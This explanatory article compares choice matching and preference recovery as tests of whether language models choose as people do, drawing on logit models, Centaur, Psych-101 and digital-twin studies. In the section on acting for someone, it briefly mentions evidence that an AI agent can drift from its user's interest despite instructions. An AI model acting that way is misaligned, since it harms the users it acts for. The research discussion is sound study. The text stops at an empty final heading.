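# Testing AI against human choices: recovering preferences or matching behaviour

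## What it means for an AI to choose as people do

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that answers questions in text can also choose between two flights, two insurance policies or two answers in a poll. Researchers compare such choices with people's in two main ways. In choice matching, they put the same questions to the system and to people, and score how often the choices agree or how close the system's probabilities come to the human ones. In preference recovery, they use a choice model, a formula that gives the probability of each option from its attributes and a set of weights. They fit the weights once to people's choices and once to the system's, then compare the trade-offs that the two fits imply, such as how many dollars an hour is worth. In most of this research the system is a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.

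Researchers use both tests. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) catalogues how they check simulated people against real ones. One listed study measured the distance between language models' answers and those of World Values Survey respondents in five countries. Another fitted a choice model to shopping decisions simulated by a GPT model, then compared the coefficients and implied willingness to pay with estimates for real people. Matching is more common. In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that most evaluations of choice check only whether outcomes agree, which leaves open whether people and language models weigh the same things. They argue that recovered weights, unlike match rates, carry over to new settings.

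An AI system can pass a test of whether it recovers people's preferences but fail a test of whether it matches their behaviour, or the reverse. How much that matters depends on what the system is for.

### Forecasting, standing in, acting for someone

Economists built choice models to forecast what people will do. In the early 1970s, San Francisco was about to open BART, a new electric railway, and the official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of work trips. The economist Daniel McFadden and his team surveyed individual travellers, modelled how each chose among ways of getting to work, and forecast 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden writes in Access Magazine that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons": it had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus, and these errors offset each other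 in the total.

Language models now make some forecasts of this kind. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues gave models the materials of real social science experiments and asked how people would respond. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were systematically too large. The Australian university QUT cautions, in its summary of Ashokkumar and colleagues' study, that a system that predicts human responses does not necessarily understand human behaviour.

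A narrower task for a language model is standing in for survey respondents. The researcher describes a person or a population to the model, asks it a poll question and treats the output as an estimate of the human answer. Chidichimo and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells such simulations, call the results silicon samples. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* that survey teams use them to pretest questionnaires, to fill in subgroups with too few respondents and sometimes to replace the survey.

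An AI's choice matters more when it acts on someone's behalf, because the choice takes effect. People already use AI agents to book travel and choose insurance, and *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) gives evidence that an agent can drift from its user's interest even when instructed to serve it. Instructions also don't always include everything the user wants. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a ticket with an enormous layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

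Ellis and Huang tested the remedy of showing the agent a person's past choices. In their experiment, 267 people each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then chose from 13 new pairs. An agent that saw only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones. An agent that saw only the written instructions predicted 71%, and an agent with no information about the person predicted 65%.

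### Resembling people and serving them

People make mistakes, so an AI that chooses as they do will make mistakes too. McFadden mentions that travellers give more weight to out-of-pocket costs, such as parking charges, than to indirect ones, such as the depreciation of the car. A forecast of who will drive to work has to reproduce this uneven weighting. But an assistant advising a motorist on whether to buy a second car should presumably count depreciation in full, so copying the motorist more closely would make its advice worse.

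Researchers use "alignment" both for similarity between models and people and for compliance with human preferences and values, which blurs the distinction. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses "behavioral alignment" for the first meaning and distinguishes it from the second in a footnote.

The two aims already diverge in the way developers build language models. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it further, largely on what human raters approve of, to produce an assistant, or "aligned" model. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their aligned counterparts on about 10,000 decisions people had made in multi-round games, where players bargain, build reputations and retaliate. The base model predicted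 people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Aligned models did better in one-shot games, by about four to one, and in choices between lotteries, by about two to one. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the extra training, which they argue pulls predictions toward behaviour that people endorse and so helps only where people behave that way.

Some critics doubt that people's actual choices should guide AI at all. *Position* (2026) argues that these choices often reproduce the failures people say they want to escape, including prejudice. Mistakes are hard to tell from preferences, and choices alone may not be enough to distinguish them. The arithmetic below assumes that the traveller's weights are known and reflect what the traveller really wants.

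### A traveller in numbers

The traveller can make a trip the slow way or pay extra for a faster one. A choice model gives each option a score, which economists call its utility, by multiplying every attribute by a trade-off weight and adding up. This traveller has a weight of −0.02 per dollar and −0.6 per hour:

V = −0.02 × dollars − 0.6 × hours

Suppose the fast option costs $40 more and takes two hours less. The money counts against it by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 and the time counts for it by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so it leads by 0.4. The logit model, the most widely taught of the choice models, turns that lead into a probability:

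P(pay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)) = 0.60

When there are more options, each one's probability is its exp(V) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all of them. In TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a textbook chapter on travel choice, a commuter has scores of −0.5 for driving alone, −1.5 for sharing a ride and −3.0 for public transport, which give probabilities of 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. Adding 1 to all three scores doesn't change the probabilities, because only differences between scores matter. The formula also assumes that the ratio between a chooser's probabilities for any two options doesn't depend on which other options are available, and this is sometimes false.

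The probability follows an S-shaped curve as the lead grows, so a small change in the lead affects it much more near a tie than far from one. For the traveller, cutting the price from $40 to $30 raises the probability of paying by about five percentage points, while cutting it from $200 to $190 raises the probability by about one.

Dividing one weight by the other gives an exchange rate of 0.6 / 0.02 = 30, so an hour is worth $30. The traveller is therefore indifferent at $60 for two hours. Economists call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution, or willingness to pay when one of the things being traded is money. Governments use such rates to decide which roads and railways justify their cost. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists the US Department of Transportation's figures as $21.80 for an hour of local personal travel and $28.20 for an hour between cities. Federal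 guidance doubles the rate for time spent waiting, so an hour's value depends on how it is spent.

The traveller values two hours at $60 but still turns down the $40 offer four times in ten. The logit model accounts for this by adding a random term to each option's score, and that term can be read in more than one way without changing the formula. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, describes a chooser who always takes the best option but knows things the observer does not. The traveller may have nobody to meet at the other end today, or a good book to finish on the slow train, so the choice looks random only to the observer. Alternatively, the traveller may give different answers to the same question in the same circumstances, which is choice noise in the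 strict sense.

The random term has a size, σ, and the full formula divides the lead by it:

P(pay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−lead / σ))

The chooser almost always takes the higher-scoring option when σ is near zero, and the choice approaches a coin flip as σ grows. Choices alone reveal only each weight divided by σ, so analysts set σ to 1 by convention, and the estimated weights then reflect σ as well as preferences. As Hess and Train (2017) explain, people whose choices depend heavily on factors outside the model get small estimated weights on everything inside it, while people whom those factors barely affect get large ones. A large weight on money may therefore mean that a person is thrifty or only that their choices are consistent. The exchange rate is unaffected because σ divides both weights and cancels.

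### Two language models and two verdicts

Two language models, A and B, get the same offers. The logit model fitted to A's choices has weights of −0.10 per dollar and −3.0 per hour, both five times the traveller's. The one fitted to B's choices has weights of −0.02 per dollar, the same as the traveller's, and −1.2 per hour, twice the traveller's. The table gives the probability of paying to save two hours.

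| Price of saving two hours | Price per hour | Traveller | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| $40 | $20 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| $90 | $45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| $140 | $70 | 0.17 | less than 0.01 | 0.40 |

A's exchange rate is 3.0 / 0.10, or $30 an hour, the same as the traveller's, so A passes a test that compares exchange rates. It also favours the same option as the traveller at every price. But A's choices have a fifth of the noise of the traveller's, so A fails a test that compares probabilities. It takes the $40 offer 88 times in 100, where the traveller takes it 60 times, and at $140 it almost never pays, while the traveller still pays about one time in six.

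B's exchange rate is $60 an hour, twice the traveller's. Preference recovery detects this difference immediately, but choice matching may miss it, because B and the traveller favour different options only when an hour saved costs between $30 and $60. If a questionnaire offered to save the two hours for $20, $40 and $140, a researcher who recorded the option each was likelier to choose would find perfect agreement. The $90 offer would reveal the difference, since the traveller pays with probability 0.35 and B with probability 0.65, but only if the researcher thought to include it.

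Comparing probabilities instead of likelier options is still misleading. Over the four prices in the table, B's probabilities differ from the traveller's by 0.24 on average and A's by 0.26, so B, which has the wrong exchange rate, would rank slightly above A, which has the right one. Comparing raw weights would also mislead, because both of A's weights are off by a factor of five, while B's weight on money is exactly right.

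A railway that wants to predict how many of a thousand such travellers will buy the $40 upgrade should not use A, which predicts about 880 buyers when only 600 will buy. But A may well make better bookings than the traveller does. If the refusals at $40 are mistakes, each one loses $20 of value by the traveller's own estimate, and A makes far fewer of them. If the traveller has private reasons for refusing on certain days, A's consistency is a fault, because it will buy the upgrade on days when the traveller would rather have the book. In either case B is the worse agent, because when offered two hours for $90 it buys them about two times in three, although they are worth only $60 to the traveller.

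### Accuracy, log-likelihood and choice shares

"Agreement" in choice matching can mean several quantities, and A and B fare differently on each.

Accuracy is the fraction of human choices predicted correctly. Here, each language model's prediction is the option it gives the higher probability. At $40, A and B both predict that the traveller will pay, and both are right 60% of the time. At $90, A predicts that the traveller will refuse and is right 65% of the time, while B still predicts that the traveller will pay and is right 35% of the time.

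If the researcher instead lets the language model make one choice of its own, noise included, and checks it against one human choice, a system scores higher by being more consistent than the people it imitates. A perfect copy of the traveller, with the same weights and the same noise, would match the traveller at $40 only 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 52% of the time. System A, which makes the traveller's more common choice 88% of the time, would match 0.88 × 0.60 + 0.12 × 0.40 = 58% of the time. Chidichimo and colleagues guard against this by measuring how often people repeat their own answers and using that rate as the reference, so a language model that repeats itself more often than people do scores lower.

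Log-likelihood takes the probability that the predictor gave to the option the person actually chose, takes its logarithm, and averages over choices. The result is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. It punishes misplaced certainty severely. For the $40 offer the expected scores are:

- −0.67 for a predictor that knows the traveller's true probabilities
- −0.69 for a coin flip, which gives each option 0.5
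- −0.83 for B
- −0.93 for A

A does worse than the coin, despite naming the likelier option correctly at every price.

Comparing accuracy with log-likelihood can therefore help diagnose what has gone wrong. Binz and colleagues scored language models by log-likelihood on Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses from some 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments. They found that the training that turns a base model into an assistant makes the model worse at predicting people's responses. Accuracy fell too, so overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation. If assistants were simply like A, right about the likelier answer but much too sure of it, their accuracy should have held steady or risen.

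Choice shares are the fractions of a population that pick each option. For questions with separate answer categories, Chidichimo and colleagues compare predicted and actual shares using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between them over all the options. If everybody in a population were like the traveller, A's distance at $40 would be 0.28.

Bang and colleagues square the gaps instead, and convert the result into a number of respondents, a unit that survey firms can use. A random sample of people also misses the true shares, by an amount that depends on its size. With a 60/40 split, 100 respondents miss by roughly 4.9 percentage points per option, and halving that error takes 400 respondents. A language model is "worth" r respondents if its average squared error over a set of questions equals that of r randomly drawn people. On questions like the $40 offer, A would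 be worth about three. The sixteen real language models they tested were worth between 6 and 23 respondents on 961 questions from older surveys, and between 7 and 49 on polls conducted after the models were trained.

A system can match the share of people who make each choice without being able to predict what any individual will choose. Suppose 60% of a population always pay and 40% never do. A system that gives everyone a 0.60 probability of paying reproduces the shares perfectly but cannot tell payers from refusers. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found something close to this when it tested language models as survey respondents. Averaged over realistic profiles of the population, the models' output gave a cheap first estimate of how answers would divide, but other respondents' answers gave a better one. No model predicted a particular person's answers better than the frequencies of other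 people's answers did.

### The noise ceiling

An accuracy of 60% is the best anyone could achieve at $40, though it sounds poor. If people pick an option 60% of the time and the predictor knows nothing more about the occasion, always predicting that option is right 60% of the time, always predicting the other is right 40% of the time, and any mixture falls in between. This limit is the noise ceiling, which *Validating language models as study participants* defines as the maximum predictive performance any model could reach. The article notes that this ceiling is low in psychology.

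The ceiling on accuracy depends on the information the predictor has as well as on the noise. Suppose half of a group of travellers would pay with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. The overall rate is still 60%, and so is the ceiling for a predictor that cannot tell the halves apart. A predictor that can tell them apart predicts payment for the first half and refusal for the second, and is right 90% and 70% of the time, or 80% overall. Some of the apparent noise was a difference between the two halves. If instead 60% of the travellers always paid and the rest never did, the ceiling would rise from 60% to 100% once the predictor could identify them.

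The best score a predictor can expect depends on the measure. For log-likelihood on the $40 offer, it is −0.67 rather than zero. A predictor can in principle match the true choice shares exactly, because averaging over many people removes the noise. But the human benchmark is usually a finite poll, so even a perfect prediction will appear to miss by the poll's sampling error.

The 74% accuracy of Ellis and Huang's AI agent should not be judged against 100%, because some people would not have repeated their own choices. For comparison, Ellis and Huang fitted a standard economic model of risk-taking, with logit choice noise, to the same 13 choices that the agent had seen. It predicted 75% of the later choices, a difference that could easily be chance. That two such different predictors reached about the same accuracy suggests, but does not prove, that little more can be learned from 13 choices.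 The agent's accuracy also varied with the question, as the S-curve predicts. It predicted 99% of choices where one lottery was plainly better and 69% on the hard pairs, most of which were close in expected value.

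## Matching observed choices and what a good score shows

Choice matching only scores predictions, so it requires no theory of how people choose. Fitting the logit model to a traveller, by contrast, assumes that the traveller weighs money and time separately and adds up the results. If the traveller decides some other way, the fitted weights may mean little. Researchers can also test a predictor on held-out people, whose choices weren't used to build it, so memorised answers don't help. If a predictor that contains no psychology beats every theory psychologists have proposed, people's choices must follow some pattern that the theories miss.

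### A neural network against theories of risk

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used choice matching to look for such a pattern in choices between two gambles. Researchers have sought a formula for these choices for almost 300 years, but the largest earlier dataset covered fewer than 300 pairs of gambles. Peterson and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 pairs. They trained neural networks (programs that learn a function from examples) on about 9,000 of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

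The networks differed in how much theory they had to obey:

- An expected-utility network multiplied the probability of each outcome by the subjective worth of the payoff and added up. It had to learn only how payoffs translate into subjective worth. It favoured the gamble that most people chose in 81.4% of pairs.
- A prospect-theory network could also treat a probability as larger or smaller than it really was. It reached 82.3%.
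- A more flexible network could combine one gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, and it predicted better again.
- An unconstrained network took in both gambles together, so the appeal of one could depend on the other. It reached 84.8%.

Predictions improved most when the two gambles were allowed to interact. How much people like a gamble therefore depends on what they are comparing it with. A formula that scores each option using only its own attributes, as the traveller's logit model does, can't capture that. None of the 21 other well-known theories that Peterson and colleagues tested predicted better than prospect theory.

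The unconstrained network explained little by itself, but Peterson and colleagues used it to find pairs of gambles on which it did much better than a classic theory. Many of these pairs either included one gamble that was better than the other in every outcome or set a likely loss against high uncertainty. The researchers then wrote a new theory in which people switch between two ways of valuing money and between two ways of treating probabilities, depending on the pair. This theory reached 84.2%, close to the unconstrained network, and a person can understand its parts.

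Predicting choices without theory takes a lot of data. On datasets as small as earlier ones, theories devised by people still predicted better than the networks. But the approach has worked beyond gambles. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than 90,000 decisions in some 2,400 two-player games, and it predicted people's decisions more accurately than the leading theories of strategic behaviour.

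### How Centaur learned and how its makers scored it

Centaur extends this method from one kind of choice to any experiment that a researcher can describe in words. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) first assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each experiment by hand as text. Each text covers one participant's whole session, starting with the instructions and then describing, for each trial in order, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next.

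They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, continuing its training on new material. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small added set, equal in number to 0.15% of the originals. Training scored the model only on how well it predicted which keys participants pressed, not on how well it predicted the wording of the instructions.

For each experiment, Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the other 10%. They scored the models by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44 and Llama without fine-tuning averaged 0.58. Specialised models from the research literature, each designed for a particular kind of task, averaged 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 0.64 to the response the person actually made, compared with about 0.57 for the specialised models.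 Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one experiment.

Part of that lead may come from unequal information. When Centaur predicts a choice, its input includes everything the participant has already done in the session, so it can adjust to somebody who is unusually cautious or presses keys at random. Each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody, so while many could learn from the rewards a participant received, they couldn't adapt to the participant's temperament.

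Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data. That data included a game about spaceships, and on the same game retold with magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 (lower is better) against 0.61 for the specialised model. In a game where people repeatedly chose among three options with unknown payoffs, Centaur scored 0.42. The specialised model, with parameters from the most similar game in Psych-101, scored 0.98, hardly better than the 1.10 from guessing. On logic questions from a law school admission test, a subject Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept out of Psych-101, Centaur scored 1.65 and plain Llama 1.92.

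Like the network trained on gambles, Centaur can be used to find what a theory misses. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, approved of each one. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people count approvals and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Written as a formula, this rule fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study but far worse than Centaur, with a misfit of 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5 on a scale that penalises extra parameters.

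Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert liked it. People apparently combined the number of approvals with the experts' reliability, so Binz and colleagues replaced the tie-break with a weighted average. The misfit fell to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, and the new formula was still simple enough to understand.

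### Prediction without explanation

That success depended on people to supply the explanation. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur leads toward a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". They write that a theory of the mind proposes mechanisms, which rule out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to become easier to retrieve over time. Citing tests of such cases by Bowers and colleagues, they argue that Centaur could reproduce either pattern, as it could almost any data with some statistical regularity. If they are right, Centaur's good score shows that human behaviour is predictable but doesn't explain why.

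Binz and colleagues checked that Centaur doesn't predict everything equally well. They used a study in which participants guessed the moves of either a person or an artificial agent in economic games. Centaur guessed people's moves with 64% accuracy and the agent's with 35%, and the original participants had also guessed people's moves more accurately. This is good evidence about what Centaur learned from Psych-101, but it doesn't address Orr and colleagues' objection, which is about what the same training could have taught Centaur from different data.

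Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur and the participants did different tasks. Many participants looked at pictures or responded under time pressure, while Centaur read a written account of the session. Nobody has given people the written version to see whether they behave the same way.

For a forecaster, a model's failure to capture how people make choices matters only if conditions change. A railway that wants to know how many passengers will buy an upgrade next month, at familiar prices, can use a good predictor without understanding it. Forecasters should still care what its predictions depend on.

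### Shortcuts in the record of past choices

Suppose a participant repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A program that always assigns a probability of 0.8 to a repeat will be right 80% of the time without knowing what the options are. Its average negative log-likelihood will be 0.50, well below the 0.69 from a coin flip. If Centaur's scores come from predicting such habits, we can learn little from them about how people respond to prices, rewards or risks.

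Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, report that much of Centaur's advantage comes from dependence between successive choices. In some experiments, Centaur still beat the specialised models after Xie and Zhu removed the task and left only the choices. In others, removing the choice history made Centaur do worse than those models.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered Centaur's input on the four tasks where it had matched people best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when they removed the instructions, and on two when they left only the sequence of choices. Finally, they replaced the instructions with a command to always answer J, whatever else the text contained. A model that followed this command would have predicted people's choices badly, but Centaur again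 beat the specialised models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. In one of the four tasks, which was about planting trees, the text without instructions still described each tree, the participant's choice and the points that followed, so a reader could work out much of the task. The order to answer J is a doubtful test because the same text showed participants pressing other keys. Centaur is meant to predict what participants do, and participants who ignore an order are likely to keep ignoring it. The success with bare choices is harder to explain away, although it held on only two of the four tasks. Centaur also predicted better with the original text than in any altered condition, so it was using at least some of what Liu and Ding removed.

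Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut explanation on many more experiments. They fine-tuned fourteen smaller language models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. They then removed information from the text in stages and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − score after removal) / (ln k − score with the full text)

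Here k is the number of options and ln k is the score from guessing. With two options, guessing scores 0.69. A model that scores 0.49 on the full text and 0.59 after part of the text is removed has kept half its advantage over guessing, so R is 0.5. The table gives the averages for eight of the models over 27 experiments.

| What the model received | R |
|---|---|
| The full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
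| Past choices in their original sentences, with details of stimuli and feedback blanked out | −0.12 |
| Past choices alone | −0.26 |

In the third row, Oh and Gobet replaced specifics with phrases such as "some points" or "a shape". The text kept its layout, and a minimal instruction still listed the allowed responses. This step accounted for 75.7% of what the models lost between the full text and the bare choices, and Oh and Gobet describe it as destroying that share of the learned information. After this change, the models did no better than guessing.

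Removing the instructions lowered the score only slightly, which agrees with Liu and Ding. The score fell sharply without the content, contradicting the view that past choices are generally enough. Xie and Zhu's result for past choices alone also held up, but only on the two tasks where they had found it. So the shortcut exists in some experiments but does not explain the average score.

Oh and Gobet ran these tests on their own models, not on Centaur. Their figures may also overstate the importance of content. A negative R means that the models did worse than guessing, so the blanked-out text caused confident mistakes. The models had not been trained on text like this, and some of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing facts. Training a model on blanked-out text from the start would show how much of the drop is due to the format.

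Another test, which avoids strange wording, also supports Oh and Gobet's reading. They shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. In one, people judged which of three objects was the odd one out, and the trials were unrelated. Shuffling them barely changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In the other, people chose between sums of money at different times, and each answer determined the next offer. Shuffling these trials did change the predictions. A model that simply tracked habits in a sequence would not show this difference between the experiments.

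### Familiar experiments and new ones

Oh and Gobet's models scored almost the same on held-out participants in the Psych-101 experiments. The eight in the main comparison ranged from 0.509 to 0.537, and a rebuilt Centaur scored within that range. Depending on the training settings, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models have come close to the noise ceiling for these experiments, but add that the training method could be the limit instead.

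On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. The larger models did clearly better, with no sign of levelling off. Fine-tuning was a less reliable advantage on these experiments, where only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, compared with all fourteen on the familiar experiments.

A researcher who compared these models only on held-out people would find little reason to prefer one to another, and could choose one that predicts much worse in the next experiment. Holding out people tests whether a system can predict other people from the same population in the same situation. Most users of simulated people want to know whether it can predict behaviour in a new situation, which requires testing it on held-out experiments. Economists face the same problem when they apply a fitted choice model to a new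 setting.

Centaur does better on new experiments than most of the small models. Binz and colleagues tested it in their 2026 work on Psych-201, the larger successor to Psych-101. On tasks outside its training, it predicted responses better than models without its fine-tuning, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

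### Simulated players in the two-step task

The scores above all come from predicting a person's next choice given that person's real earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play some games alone, including the two-step task about spaceships, and fed its own choices back to it.

The player picks one of two ships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On arrival, the player picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure, and the aliens' generosity drifts as the game goes on. Suppose that ship 1 makes a rare trip to planet B and the player finds treasure there. A player who simply repeats what paid off will take ship 1 again. Psychologists call this model-free learning. A player who thinks about the routes will switch to ship 2, because ship 2 usually goes to planet B. This is model-based learning. Researchers fit players'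 choices with a formula that mixes the two:

value of a ship = τ × model-based value + (1 − τ) × model-free value

A player with τ near 1 reasons from the routes, while a player with τ near 0 repeats whatever worked. Some people do almost purely one or the other, and some fall in between. Binz and colleagues compared the fitted values of τ for people and for Centaur's simulated games, and the two distributions had the same two-peaked shape.

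This is a harder test than predicting the next choice. In ordinary scoring, the system predicts each choice from the person's real history, whereas in a simulated game it continues from its own earlier choices, so errors can build up. A system that imitated only the average player would also have produced one cluster of similar values instead of the human spread. The method resembles preference recovery because it fits the same formula to people and to the AI and compares the estimates, but τ describes how a player learns, not how they trade off the things they want. The result suggests that Centaur could stand in for a population of players, for example to try out a new version of the experiment. But Psych-101 includes people playing the spaceship game, so Centaur was trained on data with this spread. The match also doesn't link any simulated player to a particular person.

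Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, accept that Centaur reproduces the human spread but deny that this shows a shared mechanism. Under LAPITHS, their framework for judging such claims, Centaur gets full marks for reproducing the pattern of human mistakes in the game. The framework also checks Centaur's workings against four requirements drawn from theories of human learning: updating values after each reward, calculating values from the routes, remembering the first choice until the reward arrives, and having a limited memory. Centaur meets only the third. It scores 0.96 out of 1 for matching human performance and 0.17 for structure.

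The structural score depends on debatable definitions. Da Pelo and colleagues count Centaur as failing to learn from rewards because its parameters stay fixed during a game. But each new reward is added to its input text and can change its next prediction, so someone who cares only about that effect would score it differently. The paper's main argument doesn't depend on this score. Many mechanisms can produce the same choices, so a match in behaviour, even in the spread of a fitted parameter, can't show which mechanism produced them.

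They also tried to show that ordinary language models can match people about as well as Centaur. They gave five models reference material on the game's rewards, without fine-tuning, and obtained scores from 0.54 to 0.58, against Centaur's published 0.51. This evidence is weak. They estimated each probability by asking a model the same question 150 times and counting answers, and warn that the results aren't strictly comparable with Centaur's. When they withheld the reward information for the current trial, the two models they report scored 0.669 and 0.688, barely better than a coin flip's 0.693. A real player doesn't know a trial's reward before choosing, so the earlier scores may have depended on information that no participant had.

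### Assistants, base models and personal details

Fine-tuning a language model on Psych-101 improves its predictions of people, but the training that turns models into assistants worsens them. On Psych-201, Binz and colleagues found that predictions worsened by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but they appeared in almost every comparison.

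The gap is also growing. In Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. It was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's typical reasoning errors from human writing, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. They found some loss in every domain, whereas Shapira and colleagues had found gains in some, so the additional training can still either help or hurt prediction on a particular task.

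Overconfidence explains only part of the loss, so making a model's answers more random can't fully undo it. Most language models have a temperature setting that controls this randomness, but it doesn't change which answer has the highest probability. The assistants' lower accuracy shows that the training had also changed which answers ranked highest.

Many researchers try to make a model more human by describing a person to it. Binz and colleagues tested this by putting a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers where available. The effect on predictions of that person's responses ranged from a loss of 0.02 standard deviations to a gain of 0.02. It was negligible even in studies of child development, where age is known to matter. One possible reason is that the transcript already contained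 the person's earlier responses, which may reveal more about them than age and education do. The result shows that personal details add little when a model already has a record of someone's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether they help without one.

### Agreement on averages and agreement on individuals

Studies of digital twins come closer to answering it. A digital twin is a language model given a large amount of information about one person and asked to answer as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins by giving GPT-4.1 people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to share a news article, and asked the twins the same questions.

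Accuracy is one minus the distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation across people, calculated separately for each outcome, shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
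|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75% is only slightly better than the 73% for a model given no information about the person, and random answers get 63%. The 500 answers did help to tell people apart, since they more than doubled the correlation, but at 0.197 it was still weak. The twins were also too similar to one another, with answers that varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

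Accuracy and correlation can change independently, as Peng and colleagues show with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both. It misses each person by one point and gets their average exactly right, but doesn't distinguish between them. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which also misses each person by one point but ranks them correctly and gets the average wrong. A political campaign deciding which voters to call needs the correct ranking, while a pollster estimating the overall level needs the correct average.

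The real twins did not predict averages especially well either. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error from estimating that mean by asking eight to ten people. That is near the low end of what Bang and colleagues found for simulated survey respondents.

A correlation can mislead, depending on how it is calculated. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) correlated people's answers with their twins' answers in two ways: across people for a single question (an item-level correlation, as Peng and colleagues did), and across questions for a single person (a profile correlation). Suppose that nearly everybody rates a free holiday at 6 or 7 and a cancelled train at 1 or 2. A twin that answers 6 and 2 for everyone will have an excellent profile correlation with each of these people, even though its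 answers reflect nothing specific to any of them.

In Zhang and Ma's data, profile correlations were medium to large, while most item-level correlations were below 0.30. On about half of the tasks, the item-level correlation was no better than chance. Peng and colleagues note that an earlier study, which built twins from two-hour interviews, reported a much higher correlation than theirs but calculated it across questions for each person.

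Zhang and Ma also found errors in the averages, all of them toward the correct or sensible answer. In a vaccination scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own. The reported refusal rates among the twins ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. Another test measured whether an arbitrary number sways people's estimates of how many African countries there are. The human participants had to estimate, but in three of the models at least 92% of the twins gave the right answer, 54. Most of the models reproduced between five and seven of the 16 effects that Zhang and Ma looked for, but DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11.

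Errors in averages are comparatively easy to correct if some real answers are available. Zhang and Ma used part of their human sample to correct the twins' average on each personality question. This removed most of the difference in mean trait scores but hardly changed the item-level correlations. Adding the same amount to every twin's answer changes the average without changing the order of the twins.

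## The argument for recovering preferences and whether they carry over to new settings

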